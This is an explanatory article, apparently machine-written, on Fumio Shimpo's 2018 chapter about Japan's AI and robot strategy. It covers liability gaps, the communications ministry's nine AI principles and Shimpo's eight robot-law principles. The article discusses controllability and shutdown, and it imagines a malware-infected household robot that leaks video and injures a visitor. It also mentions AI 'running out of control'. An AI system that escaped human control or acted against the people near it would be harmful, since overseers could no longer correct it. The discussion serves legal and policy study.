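# Fumio Shimpo's 2018 chapter on Japan's AI and robot strategy and its basic principles

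## What is the chapter, and what legal problem does it address?

"The principal Japanese AI and robot strategy toward establishing basic principles" is a book chapter by Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University in Japan, on Japanese policy towards artificial intelligence and robots. It is chapter 5 of the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Woodrow Barfield, a former engineering professor, and Ugo Pagallo, who teaches jurisprudence at the University of Turin. Edward Elgar, a British academic press, published the handbook on 28 December 2018.

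Japan had no general statute on AI at the time; the first came in May 2025. It had a large robot industry and some worry about losing it. In a November 2016 talk, printed as *ロボットと人工知能の普及と法的課題* ("The spread of robots and AI, and legal issues"), Shimpo (2017) said that Japan led the world in industrial robots, while many of the drones, smartphones and robot vacuum cleaners on sale were foreign products with Japanese parts inside. He linked this worry to law, saying that nobody had yet worked out systematically which legal questions robots raise.

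### The book, the article and the author

The chapter covers pages 114 to 142 of the *Research handbook on the law of artificial intelligence*. The printed contents pages list it last in the introductory part, after a chapter on learning algorithms and discrimination. It is the only one of the 25 chapters with Japan in its title. John Frank Weaver's corresponding survey of the United States is in the next part, on regulation.

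The bookseller's listing of the handbook gives the chapter a longer title, "The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Strategy and Research Toward Establishing Basic Principles". Keio University's *Papers* list uses that same title for a different work by Shimpo, a journal article of May 2018. The *Journal of Law and Information System* printed that 22-page article as *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law* (Shimpo, 2018). The article is free to read, while the chapter is behind a paywall. Keio lists the two as separate publications and marks neither as a reprint of the other. The shared title suggests that they grew out of the same work, but it does not show that they share a text, so claims from the article should be cited to the article.

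Shimpo (2025), *The Japanese perspective of regulation, management, and governance of artificial intelligence*, is a new chapter with a different argument, written for the handbook's 2025 edition. A reference to "Shimpo in the Research Handbook" is therefore ambiguous without a year.

Shimpo works in Keio's Faculty of Policy Management. Keio University's *SHIMPO, Fumio* page lists his fields as constitutional law, cyber-law and robot law. By the time of the 2016 talk, he sat on a Cabinet Office panel on AI and human society and on the communications ministry's conference on AI networking, and he chaired Kanagawa Prefecture's council on living with robots. He was also vice-chair of the OECD's working party on security and privacy. Keio University's *Are AI and data technology outpacing the law?*, a profile from November 2020, also lists a post at Japan's data protection commission. He took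 part in the Japanese AI policy discussions he writes about, which helps him describe them in detail but makes him a less detached observer.

When the chapter appeared, Shimpo was also principal investigator of the *Trans-disciplinary Research Project on Co-designing Social Systems*, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a state research funder, dates from November 2016 to March 2020. The stated reason for the project was that no one in Japan had tried to study systematically how AI and robotics affect society. Its partners included the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and Cookpad, a recipe website. Shimpo also supervised the Japanese translation of *The Laws of Robots* by Pagallo, one of the handbook's editors. The translation came out in January 2018 as *ロボット法*, literally "Robot Law".

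### Robot law, soft law and hard law

Shimpo uses "robot law" to mean a field of study, not a statute. In *The General Overview of Robot Law by Interdisciplinary Legal Fileds*, Shimpo (2017) described it as covering the questions that robots and AI raise in constitutional, administrative, civil and criminal law, and doubted that existing law could solve all of them. He was more direct in July 2018, in slides for a consumer commission under the Cabinet Office. In *AI、ロボット、IoT及びビッグデータの活用における消費者保護をめぐる諸課題について* ("Issues in consumer protection in the use of AI, robots, the internet of things and big data"), Shimpo (2018) said that passing a "Robot Law" was not the aim, and he tied this point to worries in industry and among developers.

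The same slides sort the legal issues by branch of law. Constitutional law covers privacy, equality before the law and autonomous weapons. Administrative law covers drones and self-driving cars on public roads. Civil law covers accidents, contracts and copyright in AI-made works, while criminal law covers crimes people commit with robots and police use of AI.

Soft law means non-binding principles, guidelines and standards that guide conduct, while hard law means binding rules that a court or public authority can enforce. Soft law sometimes becomes hard law. In *Have Our General AI Principles Worked?*, Shimpo (2020) gave the example of the OECD's privacy principles, which are non-binding but which national legal systems have adopted.

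### What counts as a robot

In the 2016 talk, Shimpo compared two definitions of a robot. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) calls a machine a robot if it combines sensors, an intelligence and control system, and a drive system. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, proposed in 2015 that a robot is something that can perceive its surroundings, can process what it perceives, and is organised in a way that lets it act directly on those surroundings.

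Shimpo's objection to the first definition was that METI had industrial robots in mind. He did not elaborate, and the wording hardly supports this, since the two definitions match almost part for part. The problem is probably the drive system. In *¿Qué es un robot?*, a comparison of Japanese and European definitions, Tirado Robles (2020) reports that the Japanese government had already judged the three-part definition out of date in its 2015 New Robot Strategy. The government argued that, with cloud computing and better AI, a system could interact with people and objects in the real world without any particular drive mechanism of its own. Tirado Robles adds that once sensors and motors become optional, only the intelligence is left, and "robot" begins to mean the same as "AI".

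Calo's definition is a little looser because it describes what a robot does instead of listing its parts. But it also requires direct action on the world, so a program that only gives advice on a screen might not qualify. Tomoko Nanbu, a Japanese lawyer whom Tirado Robles cites, would abandon a general definition and define "robot" separately in each statute. Tirado Robles thinks this is the best answer for now, and it is hard to disagree, because the word has to serve quite different purposes in a tax law and a road traffic law.

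### From tools to physical danger

Shimpo's statement of the legal problem again comes from the journal article, not the chapter. He starts from the premise that AI and robots are tools made by humans and that, at present, they operate only according to human intentions. As long as that is true, a person is behind whatever a machine does, and the law has long experience of dealing with people.

Shimpo argued that if autonomous robots controlled by AI come into use everywhere, the kinds of security failure that marked the growth of the internet could recur in household electronics, robots and highly automated cars. This time the harm would extend beyond "virtual spaces" and could include bodily injury. Shimpo made a similar point in the 2016 talk, saying that people tend to treat a virus on a computer as somebody else's problem, but malware in the family robot or in a moving car threatens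 the people near it.

Existing law, which legislators wrote for other purposes, covers only part of this problem. In an example from the 2018 slides, Japan's law against unauthorised computer access punishes someone who breaks into a robot over a network, but not someone who rewrites its program in person. It also does not cover any crime the intruder then uses the robot to commit, which prosecutors would have to charge under another law.

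In 2016, Shimpo asked his audience to distinguish realistic threats from unrealistic ones. He considered a machine turning on humanity of its own accord, as in the *Terminator* films, unrealistic at least for the time being. He said that the misuse of AI and AI running out of control could become immediate threats and needed work now. His view had shifted slightly by July 2018, when he put a question mark after "unrealistic" on a slide about the *Terminator* fear and, next to it, named lethal autonomous weapons as a threat that was already real.

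The distinction is useful for deciding what to regulate first, but it is not a sharp one, because "running out of control" is on the realistic side and differs from the film version mainly in motive, which matters little to the person who gets hurt. The talk also distinguishes conduct that injures people or violates their rights from conduct that is merely unpleasant, which may be more useful to lawyers in practice. He said the first kind needs measures as fast as possible. His example of the second was an AI that studies a person's behaviour and can then fairly reliably get that person to buy things.

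### The liability gap

The easiest legal gap to define is how to divide responsibility after a machine causes an accident. Shimpo described this gap in both talks, but he warned the consumer commission that it is a misconception to treat this question as the main legal issue.

Japanese law gives an injured third party two main ways to claim compensation. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, the victim must prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and breached a duty to avoid it. Under the Product Liability Act, the victim does not have to prove negligence, but must show that a product lacked the safety it should normally have and that this defect caused the damage.

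Shimpo worried that neither negligence nor product liability may cover harm caused by an autonomous machine. If an AI reached a decision by itself, outside human control, it is hard to hold that its developer should have foreseen the result, so a negligence claim fails. Product liability covers a robot with a defect, but harm from the AI's own "thinking" is harder to place because, as Shimpo pointed out in 2016, product liability does not arise for information as such. He thought current law probably could not resolve such cases.

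This argument treats two situations as one, and METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) helps to distinguish them. The Act applies only to movables, meaning physical goods that someone has manufactured or processed, so it doesn't cover AI or other software by itself. A machine with software inside is a movable, and its manufacturer can be liable. Suppose a warehouse robot swerves into a visitor. If the manufacturer built the navigation software into the robot, the visitor can sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. If another firm supplied the software separately over a network, a claim against that firm must meet the requirements of Article 709, including foreseeability. The point about information is therefore right for the software supplier, but it does not protect the robot's manufacturer from liability under the Act.

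Even in claims against the manufacturer, it remains unclear what counts as a "defect", because that depends on how safe a machine that makes its own decisions should normally be. In April 2026, METI called this an important issue and conceded that negligence is often difficult to judge when no human was making the decisions. Its guidance creates no new rules, and Japanese courts remain free to read the law differently. The gap is recognisably the same one as in Shimpo's talk nearly ten years earlier. Since the talk, the European Union has narrowed its own gap with a revised directive that counts software as a product. The directive took effect in December 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law.

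Existing law works fairly well while AI remains a tool, as a case in the guidance shows. A driver followed a car navigation system down a narrow road, where overgrown trees scratched the car, and sued the system's makers for negligence and under the Product Liability Act. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim on 4 December 2018, about three weeks before the handbook came out. The driver could see the road and should have used their own judgment, so the route guidance was not the legal cause of the scratches. That reasoning applies only when a human makes the final decision. METI thinks most AI in use still supports human decisions, but it sees a kind emerging that people rely on instead of their own judgment, and the court's reasoning does not cover that kind.

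Some Japanese lawyers thought from the start that the worry was overdone. Morita (2017), in *An Economic Analysis of the Legal Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI will never be perfect, so preventing accidents requires care from everyone involved, including users and victims. A negligence rule can produce that care, and so can a strict liability rule that reduces the award when the victim was careless. Morita concluded that Japan's present law is in principle of this type, with some uncertainties, and that the AI industry has little to fear from it. But Morita was answering a different question from Shimpo's, since rules can give companies sound incentives overall and still leave a particular victim unable to prove a case against anyone. On the uncertainties, Shimpo has some support in METI's guidance, which mentions an opinion that the lack of precedents and of an agreed reading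 of the law has discouraged the development and adoption of AI.

### An "AI person"

One way to close such a gap would be to hold the machine itself responsible. Shimpo raised this idea in the 2016 talk, but in response to unemployment rather than accidents. He expected AI to take over simple work and put people out of jobs. He suggested that the law, which already treats companies as persons, might one day recognise an "AI person" too. This differed from the usual advice to look for work that only humans can do. An AI person's rights would bring the three duties that Japan's constitution places on the people: to work, to pay tax and to see that children receive an education, though the last does not suit a robot well. If a company replaced staff with AI, the AI could pay the tax on the labour it had taken over.

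The July 2018 slides turn the idea into a list of questions. They mention taxing AI persons as a possible way to fund a basic income, and describe the European Parliament's proposal for "electronic persons", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would have to make good the damage they cause. Neither talk explains where a robot would get the money for taxes or damages. Without an answer, a robot's owner might use its legal status to avoid paying them.

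Shimpo also described the obstacle in existing law, which treats a robot as a movable thing that can be the object of a contract but not a party to one. He expected situations in which a robot would nevertheless look like a party, and he considered applying the rules for minors to them. He asked whether a contract with an immature AI should be void, like one that a child makes without a guardian's consent. He also asked whether the contract should stand if the AI had passed itself off as a human adult, as a contract does when a minor lies about his age.

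## What government strategy does the chapter describe?

The strategy in the chapter's title probably spans more than one document. Several parts of the Japanese government were working on robots and AI between 2015 and 2018, and neither the title nor the abstract of Shimpo's 2018 journal article on Japanese AI and robot law, strategy and research trends singles one out. In a November 2016 talk, Shimpo described the government's New Robot Strategy of 2015 and mentioned three newer efforts on AI: an expert conference at the communications ministry, a research project at the education ministry, and the Cabinet Office panel on AI and human society. The talk is good evidence of which policies he thought important, but not of what the chapter says about each. It also came eight months before the communications ministry's experts published their draft principles for AI developers.

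### The New Robot Strategy

Japanese AI policy began around 2015 as a branch of innovation policy, which Ichikawa (2025) describes as traditionally led by METI. It started with robots, in the *New Robot Strategy*, a five-year plan from the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization dated 10 February 2015. Japan then had about half of the world market for industrial robots by value. But China's annual robot installations had risen from 4,000 in 2005 to 37,000 in 2013, more than Japan's, and Google had recently bought seven robot companies. The plan warned that Japan could excel at craftsmanship and still lose the business, a worry that Shimpo repeated almost word for word in his talk.

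The plan starts from three changes in robots. They were becoming autonomous, able to learn and act on their own initiative. They were also becoming information terminals, which collect data and deliver services as phones and computers do. Finally, they were being connected to networks, so that each would work as part of a larger system. On this view, a car, a household appliance or even a house could count as a robot, which explains why the government no longer required a robot to have a drive mechanism. Shimpo summed up the strategy by the same three features.

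The government wanted Japan to become a world centre of robot innovation, lead the world in using robots in daily life, and take the lead in a new era of robots that exchange data, partly by shaping international standards. The target sectors were manufacturing; services; nursing and medical care; infrastructure, disaster response and construction; and agriculture and food. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Summary of Japan's Robot Strategy* (2015) lists targets for most of them. By 2020 robots were to do 25% of assembly work at large manufacturers and 10% at smaller ones, at a time when robots did about 7% of car assembly. The share of people willing to have robots used in their own care was to rise from 65.1% to 80%, an unusual target that shows how early public acceptance became a policy aim in its own right.

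On law, the plan called for both deregulation and new rules. Three examples show the mixture:

- **Road traffic law** classed small electric personal vehicles as cars or mopeds, so in principle nobody could ride them on public roads unless they met the safety standards for those vehicles. The government planned to decide what to do after trials in the city of Tsukuba.
- **The Radio Act** did not suit machines that use radio for steering, sending images and detecting obstacles. The plan was to write new rules that would let robots share frequencies with existing users.
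- **Aviation law** had no clear operating rules for small drones, and the government promised to examine whether it needed them.

Seven of the eight headings in the plan's list of legal reforms are about getting robots into use, and one is about protecting consumers. Under the consumer heading, the government promised to consider how product safety law should deal with serious robot accidents, including how far a manufacturer's responsibility extends. This is the closest the list comes to the liability gap that worried Shimpo, but the list contains no proposal for closing that gap.

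In *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots*, Weng (2017) doubted that amending old laws would be enough. Weng had studied Japan's special zones, where companies test robots among the public under relaxed rules, and thought they were useful for finding unexpected risks. But Weng also wanted new laws, including a robot safety act and a "humanoid morality act" on how people may use and treat humanlike machines.

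### The communications ministry's expert groups

Three successive groups at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications worked on AI principles. Souichirou Kozuka's *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018) gives the fullest account of them. The first group met in early 2015. Its twelve members were mostly engineers and economists, and none were lawyers. The second met from February to June 2016 and had 47 members, including Shimpo and a few other lawyers. The third, the Conference toward AI Network Society, began in October 2016 with 34 members and four advisers. The ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced the conference's report on 28 July 2017, with the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" attached to the report.

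The ministry had a foreign audience in mind for the guidelines from the start. In April 2016, during Japan's G7 presidency, the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented an early version to the other G7 countries and suggested that a body such as the OECD take up the discussion. The reasoning, according to Tsuchiya's (2018) slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, was that guidelines shared across borders by governments, companies and others would help to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

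The early version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, was the handout for the G7 ministers and has eight principles. The 2017 draft adds a ninth, collaboration between systems, and puts it first. It also softens the wording. The handout speaks of "ensuring" that people can explain and verify what a system does and "ensuring" its robustness, while the 2017 draft says developers should "pay attention to" these matters. While the guidelines were in preparation, JANE, a Japanese business association, had told the ministry that AI innovation needs a free and open environment and that it would be better to deal with future privacy issues at the end-user stage. No source connects the softer wording to this lobbying, but the change went in the direction that business wanted.

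### The nine principles

Kozuka groups the principles by purpose. Collaboration is meant to promote the benefits of AI, the six principles from transparency to ethics to reduce its risks, and the last two to make users willing to accept it. The table summarises his account of the principles and the official comments on them.

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Help systems connect and work together, through common standards, open interfaces and fair patent licensing |
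| Transparency | Make it possible to check inputs and outputs and to explain a system's judgments |
| Controllability | Test systems in advance and consider ways for people to intervene |
| Safety | Prevent harm to life, body or property through a system's moving parts |
| Security | Protect systems against intruders, physical attacks and accidents |
| Privacy | Assess the risks in advance, for private life and communications as well as personal data |
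| Ethics | Respect human dignity and autonomy, and prevent unfair discrimination that comes from prejudice in training data |
| User assistance | Provide interfaces that are easy to use and give people real choices, including vulnerable people |
| Accountability | Give users and others affected information, and involve them through dialogue |

**Transparency** is hardest to achieve in systems that keep learning after their developers have finished the code. On Kozuka's strict reading of the principle, developers are not excused because a system learned its harmful behaviour later, and they should make it possible to find out afterwards how it did so. Shimpo had noted in his talk that investigators explain a self-driving car's accident by analysing its logs, so somebody has to decide how to manage them.

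Under the **controllability** principle, developers should verify and validate a system before it goes into use. They should also consider human supervision and emergency measures for when it is in use, such as shutting it down or disconnecting it from the network. The drafters disagreed about this principle. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) is a critical study based on policy documents and on 2021 interviews with three members of the government's expert committees. One interviewee said that computer scientists in the group expected humans to be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars said that humans must control it. The drafters chose abstract, non-binding language so that both sides could agree. On this point the guidelines look very much like a compromise, although Kozuka thought that they expressed a vision of a future society and were more than a compromise between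 interests.

**Accountability** has two parts. Developers should give users the information they need to choose and use a system, and they should explain its technical characteristics and discuss it with the people it affects. Kozuka warned that if accountability means only explaining, a developer who has described the system properly might seem to have passed all the risk to the user. In ordinary legal English, though, "accountable" means answerable, and a provider may have to answer for the results however good the explanation was. This difference matters a great deal to the victim of a robot accident, since an explanation alone provides no compensation.

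### Society 5.0 and the rivalry between ministries

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, had a larger plan called "Society 5.0", introduced in the government's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan of 2016. The name refers to a fifth stage of society, after the hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information stages. Sensors would collect data from the physical world, AI would analyse it, and the results would return to people in their daily lives. The aim was to combine economic growth with solutions to social problems such as ageing.

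In May 2016 the Cabinet Office set up the Advisory Board on AI and Human Society, on which Shimpo sat. Harayama (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, describes the board as part of the structure around the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs. The Cabinet Office limited the board to existing or near-term technology and told it to work from concrete cases and weigh benefits against risks. The board's report covered law, education and research ethics. According to University Journal Online, it also raised the possibility of new social pathologies, including dependence on AI, overconfidence in it and excessive rejection of it.

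The communications ministry had a similar but rival vision, the "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live in harmony with AI networks and share data and knowledge freely and safely. Kozuka saw a possible conflict with Society 5.0, which the whole cabinet backed. The ministry's conference also discussed self-driving cars and medicine, which belong to other ministries. It could do so because it was informal, run by the ministry's policy research institute with no basis in statute. But Japanese officials traditionally consider it improper to enter another agency's jurisdiction, and other parts of government were soon producing their own reports on both subjects.

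One interviewee in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* described a struggle between three ministries over who should own AI. In this account, METI could claim AI as an industry, the education ministry could claim it as a technology, and the communications ministry could claim it as telecommunications by talking about AI *networks*. Another interviewee thought the phrase "AI network society" came from a Japanese way of thinking in which humans and machines depend on each other. Shimpo had also told his audience that Japanese people are more optimistic about robots than others, and had mentioned religion and the comic-book robot Astro Boy. Kozuka found no trace of such a culture in the guidelines. The bureaucratic explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the odd word "network", which the cultural explanation does not require.

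The Cabinet Office had the stronger position in this contest. In April 2018 it set up its own group on principles for a "human-centred AI society", which used the communications ministry's guidelines as material for discussion. Kozuka expected the group to produce similar rules, and the principles that followed in 2019 largely merged the ministry's work into one document.

### Why the guidelines were not binding

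Because AI was still developing quickly, the draft states that it was "NOT appropriate" (capitals in the original) to treat the guidelines as a step towards regulation. The drafters wanted to avoid an excessive burden on developers and expected to revise the text as the technology changed. They also hoped that other countries would adopt it, which is easier to ask if the text is not binding. As a historical example of what they feared, Weng cites a nineteenth-century British law that required a man with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a steam-powered car. Some researchers blame such laws for the British car industry falling behind those of Germany and France.

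Kozuka also thinks legal habits matter. Some European countries have responded to new technologies with strict liability, which makes whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the damage it causes, without proof of fault. Japan has rarely imposed it in advance, with mining and nuclear power as the main exceptions. It has often preferred what Kozuka calls state-induced self-regulation, in which the government brings industry and experts together to write rules that companies then follow voluntarily. He suggests this can win public trust in a new technology without the risk that an early law stifles it.

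Kozuka thinks the drafters deliberately avoided saying who pays when something goes wrong, although the draft mentions "risk" repeatedly. Apparently they did not want to prejudge a court's decision. He also suggests that the guidelines could work as a kind of "safe harbour". A developer who followed them would not be exempt from liability, but could at least show that there was no bad motive.

That is an inference, and the guidelines could also have the opposite effect. If developers should test a system in advance under the guidelines, a victim's lawyer can cite them in a negligence claim against a developer who did not, as Kozuka noticed. The principles might therefore help decide a negligence case even though nobody could be sued simply for breaking them.

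### The charge of ethics-washing

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* is much harsher about the whole approach. It accuses Japan of ethics-washing on a national scale, or using ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation. It argues that Japan's sets of principles hardly define their terms and have no means of implementation. It also argues that they place the dangers of AI in the future, so developers need not change what they do now, and problems such as discrimination against women remain. As one example, it cites the Cabinet Office group that drew up the 2019 principles, which promised a society without gender barriers although only 13.8% of its members were women.

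The paper also argues that the government cared less about the content of the principles than about appearing to lead internationally, especially in the eyes of Japanese voters and rival ministries. The drafters had built the principles largely from American and other foreign models. All three interviewees replied that the work had influenced the OECD's 2019 AI principles. They had served on the committees and so had an interest in believing this. But some influence is plausible, because the ministry put its proposal to the G7 in 2016, and two conference members presented the draft at a symposium that the ministry and the OECD co-sponsored in October 2017.

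The complaint about implementation is well founded. Kozuka, a more sympathetic reader, had already pointed out in 2018 that the guidelines never mention enforcement, even in their instructions to developers to build in safety or privacy by design. The charge about motives is weaker because it rests largely on interpretation and three interviews, and because the drafters were open about not wanting regulation.

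Japan was also willing to make binding rules for new machines. In early 2015 the government was still considering whether small drones needed rules. By November 2016 Shimpo could report that it had amended the aviation law and extended the no-fly areas, while legal work on AI had only just begun. Drone technology was also changing quickly, so the pace of change alone cannot explain the difference. Drones are easier to regulate because everyone can see what they are and what happens if they fall. Self-driving cars fell somewhere between drones and AI. In March 2018 a transport ministry study group took up the liability question that the AI guidelines had left aside, and concluded that the existing compensation law for car accidents needed some changes but no radical restructuring.

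## What principles did Shimpo propose, and why principles?

Shimpo's own list is older than the official ones. He presented it on 11 October 2015 at a meeting to prepare for a Japanese robot law society, six months before the communications minister took a set of AI principles to the other G7 countries. In the title of his talk, he asked why there should be "robot law" at all. In English he calls the list the "New Eight Principles of Laws of Robotics (Tentative Proposal by Dr. Shimpo)". For the details, Shimpo's 2020 article cites the chapter and his 2017 overview of robot law, among other works.

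### A European prompt and a privacy model

RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project, published guidelines on regulating robotics in September 2014. Shimpo says they gave him the first hint for his own principles. He considers them the first attempt to study the legal problems of robots systematically, although the project had to start from particular problems and did not produce a systematic set of guidelines.

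Shimpo concluded from RoboLaw that a general list of principles was needed, but RoboLaw did not provide one. He based the form of his list on the privacy principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 1980. The OECD list also has eight principles: limits on collecting personal data, data quality, a stated purpose, limits on use, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability.

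In his November 2016 talk, Shimpo named his principles without defining them, so the meanings in this table are inferences from the models he used.

| Shimpo's principle | Nearest model | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Humans first | Asimov's First Law | People's safety comes before the robot's task and before the robot itself |
| Obedience to orders | Asimov's Second Law | A robot does what people tell it to do |
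| Secrecy | Neither list; closest to a doctor's or lawyer's duty of confidence | What a robot picks up about the people around it stays private |
| Use limitation | OECD, same name | Nobody uses the robot, or its data, beyond the intended purpose |
| Security safeguards | OECD, same name | Someone protects the robot against break-ins, tampering and loss of data |
| Openness and transparency | OECD, "openness" | People can find out what the robot does and who runs it |
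| Individual participation | OECD, same name | People can see and challenge what a robot has recorded about them |
| Responsibility | OECD, "accountability" | Someone answers for compliance with the other principles |

Shimpo's borrowing from the OECD is clearest in Japanese, where the last five principles on both lists have the same names and order, except that he added "transparency" to "openness". He replaced the OECD's other principles (collection limits, data quality and stated purpose) with humans first, obedience and secrecy.

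Leaving out the OECD's purpose specification principle creates a small problem. The OECD's use limitation principle restricts the use of data to the purposes already specified, unless the person consents or the law allows another use. A use limitation for robots also requires somebody to specify what the robot is for, which is harder with a general-purpose machine than with a customer database.

### Why Asimov's laws were not enough

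Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) reprints the three laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his science fiction. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Shimpo proposed principles closely resembling the laws on harm and obedience. He left out self-preservation, although the owner of an expensive robot might want it to protect itself from damage.

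Shimpo told his 2016 audience that Asimov's laws are only ideas, and that society needs something with the force of a law or a norm. He did not argue the point at length, but two reasons support it. Asimov attributed the laws to the 56th edition of a fictional handbook, dated 2058, and no legislature has passed them. He also addressed them to robots, which cannot owe legal duties as long as the law treats them as things.

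Takato Natsui, another Japanese legal scholar, starts from a related idea in *アシモフの原則の終焉* ("The end of Asimov's principles"). Natsui (2017) describes law as one tool for controlling things through norms, and thinks it pointless to discuss norms for something nobody can control. If a robot can be controlled, then, the norms can apply to whoever controls it.

Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in the British list *Principles of robotics*, address their rules to the people who design, sell and use robots, and treat humans as the responsible agents. By comparison, Shimpo's "obedience to orders" seems to come from science fiction, because it reads as a duty of the robot. It makes better legal sense as the manufacturer's duty to build a robot that follows its authorised user and stops when told to.

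Even then, the principle cannot mean obedience at every step. Shimpo (2016), in *法・経済・経営とAI・ロボット技術の対話による将来の社会制度の共創* ("Co-creating future social institutions through dialogue between law, economics, management and AI and robot technology"), the first annual report of his JST-funded project, notes that an AI that needed a human instruction for each action would have no reason to exist. The benefit of automation grows with the system's autonomy. So the principle has to let a robot choose its own means while leaving a person in charge of the ends, and the phrase "obedience to orders" doesn't specify where to draw that line.

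Shimpo's objection to Asimov's laws could also be made to his own list, which had no legal force because it was a professor's tentative proposal to a preparatory meeting. But unlike Asimov's laws, most of Shimpo's principles had already served as models for statutes in another field, and legislators knew how to use them.

### A household robot with malware

Shimpo's 2016 example of malware in a family robot is a good test of the eight principles. In his July 2018 slides, Shimpo added that a robot's cameras, microphones and sensors may constantly record their surroundings, and that malware might make a robot commit crimes by itself. The details that follow are only an illustration. Suppose the robot brings medicine to an elderly woman in her flat and has an arm for lifting things. An intruder infects it through a software flaw. The robot then sends video of the flat to a stranger, and its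 arm swings round and breaks a visitor's wrist.

Several of the principles clearly apply to the video. Whoever was responsible for security should have protected the robot against the intrusion. Sending the pictures out breaches secrecy. It also breaches use limitation, because the camera was there to help the robot navigate. The slides call this "function creep", the use of a function for something other than its original purpose. Use limitation would also apply to function creep that involves no criminal, such as the manufacturer quietly keeping the same pictures to train its next model.

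Individual participation works better than one might expect, because data protection law protects the person the data describe, regardless of who owns the equipment. On that model, the visitor, who never bought or agreed to anything, could ask what the robot had recorded and have those records deleted. The principle offers no remedy for the visitor's injured wrist.

The principle of obedience depends on the one about security. A robot cannot distinguish an intruder's command from a legitimate order if the command carries the right credentials, so obedience is useful only after someone has decided whose orders count and made them hard to forge. Obedience can also conflict with preventing harm. The woman may order the infected robot to carry on because she needs her medicine. Asimov ranked his laws, so a robot in one of his stories would put preventing harm above obeying an order. The name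 "humans first" suggests a similar ranking, but the talk contains no rule for conflicts. Even a strict ranking would not settle this case, since both the arm and a missed dose could hurt her.

Transparency conflicts with privacy and security. To investigate what went wrong, the manufacturer needs the robot's logs, which may include film of the woman at home, so an open investigation reduces her privacy. The manufacturer should also tell other owners about the flaw, but if it publishes the details before a repair is ready, other intruders can exploit them. Security researchers deal with this by agreeing on a delay before publication, a detail too specific for a one-word principle.

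The principle relevant to the broken wrist is responsibility. The OECD guidelines place accountability on the "data controller", the party that decides about the content and use of the data. A household robot often has no such single party. One firm built the arm, another may have supplied the software, the owner may have ignored an update, and the intruder wrote the malware. The principle implies that somebody must answer for the injury but does not specify who. If the software came separately over a network, the liability gap described earlier also applies to the visitor's injury.

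Criminal law hardly helps. The slides include the case of Winny, a Japanese file-sharing program whose developer was tried for aiding copyright infringement. The court acquitted him because it could not find that he knew and accepted that people were highly likely to use the program to infringe. Shimpo asked how far an AI's developer would be responsible if a robot took part in a crime, and left the question open. In the malware case, the developer is further removed from the crime than Winny's developer was, so the obvious defendant is the intruder, whom the police may not be able to find.

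### The case for starting with principles

Legislators find it hard to write detailed rules for accidents that have not happened. In 2020, Shimpo said he had proposed principles because people would need a common, general understanding before they considered rules and regulation. In the talk, he similarly called the eight principles a shared basis for thinking about how to use robots.

His project's annual report helps to explain the appeal of principles. Shimpo and his colleagues sorted problems into four groups: those that already exist, those likely to arise soon, those certain to arise although no case has yet occurred, and those nobody has thought of. The report does not connect these groups with the eight principles, but a general statement of what to protect is about all anyone can prepare for a problem nobody has thought of.

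Shimpo tentatively called this approach "Robot Law by Design". The name resembles "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy protection into a product from the start, but Shimpo wanted to design the law itself. In the talk, he said that people should design the principles of robot law in advance instead of thinking about them afterwards. By July 2018 he was less sure that this would work for technology that changes quickly, and on one of his slides he asked whether a "by design" response is possible.

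He also had a more competitive reason. In the 2018 slides, he complained that people in Japan do not appreciate the advantage of setting the rules, and that they are reluctant to help write rules but eager to comply with them. He wanted Japan to seek "international initiative" rather than international harmony, and warned that careless cooperation could let others steal information and know-how. In its final phase, the project planned to promote principles that might become international standards and to press the OECD and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, to work on rules.

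This argument is about timing, so it applies to binding rules at least as well as to principles. Shimpo's own example is the European Union, which adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with the stricter General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. Other countries had to respond to both. But principles are quicker to write, and a country without a market as large as the EU's may have few other ways to go first.

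### Soft law, or a first step towards legislation?

Shimpo was open to binding rules, although he wrote on a 2018 slide that nobody was trying to pass a "Robot Law". The same slide distinguishes regulation that gets in the way from necessary regulation that does not yet exist. Later in the slides, he suggests a binding rule that might be necessary in future, as part of an imaginary "AI Consumer Contract Act". A business that used advanced AI profiling to sell to consumers would have to make sure they knew, before ordering, that they were dealing with an AI. Otherwise, any order the AI had persuaded a consumer to place would be void.

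In the project plan, which dates from the project's early years, Shimpo's team already intended to propose legislation for Japan alongside its international principles, with arrangements for enforcing that legislation at home and across borders. In slides from December 2019, Shimpo placed the eight principles at a stage of "trial and error", while the technology was still in research and development, and legal norms at the stage of practical use.

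Shimpo therefore argues for principles as a first step, whereas the communications ministry's experts did not want their nine principles to lead to regulation. Kozuka calls the experts' approach state-induced self-regulation, a label that fits Shimpo's plan much less well.

The history of the OECD privacy principles is the best evidence that such a first step can lead to legislation. According to Shimpo, many member countries had no privacy law in 1980, and the guidelines recommended only that governments take the principles into account in domestic law, avoid using privacy as an excuse to block data flows, cooperate on implementation, and agree promptly on procedures for applying the guidelines. By 2020 every member had a law on personal data, and countries outside the OECD had built the eight principles into theirs. The OECD left the principles unchanged when it revised the guidelines in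 2013.

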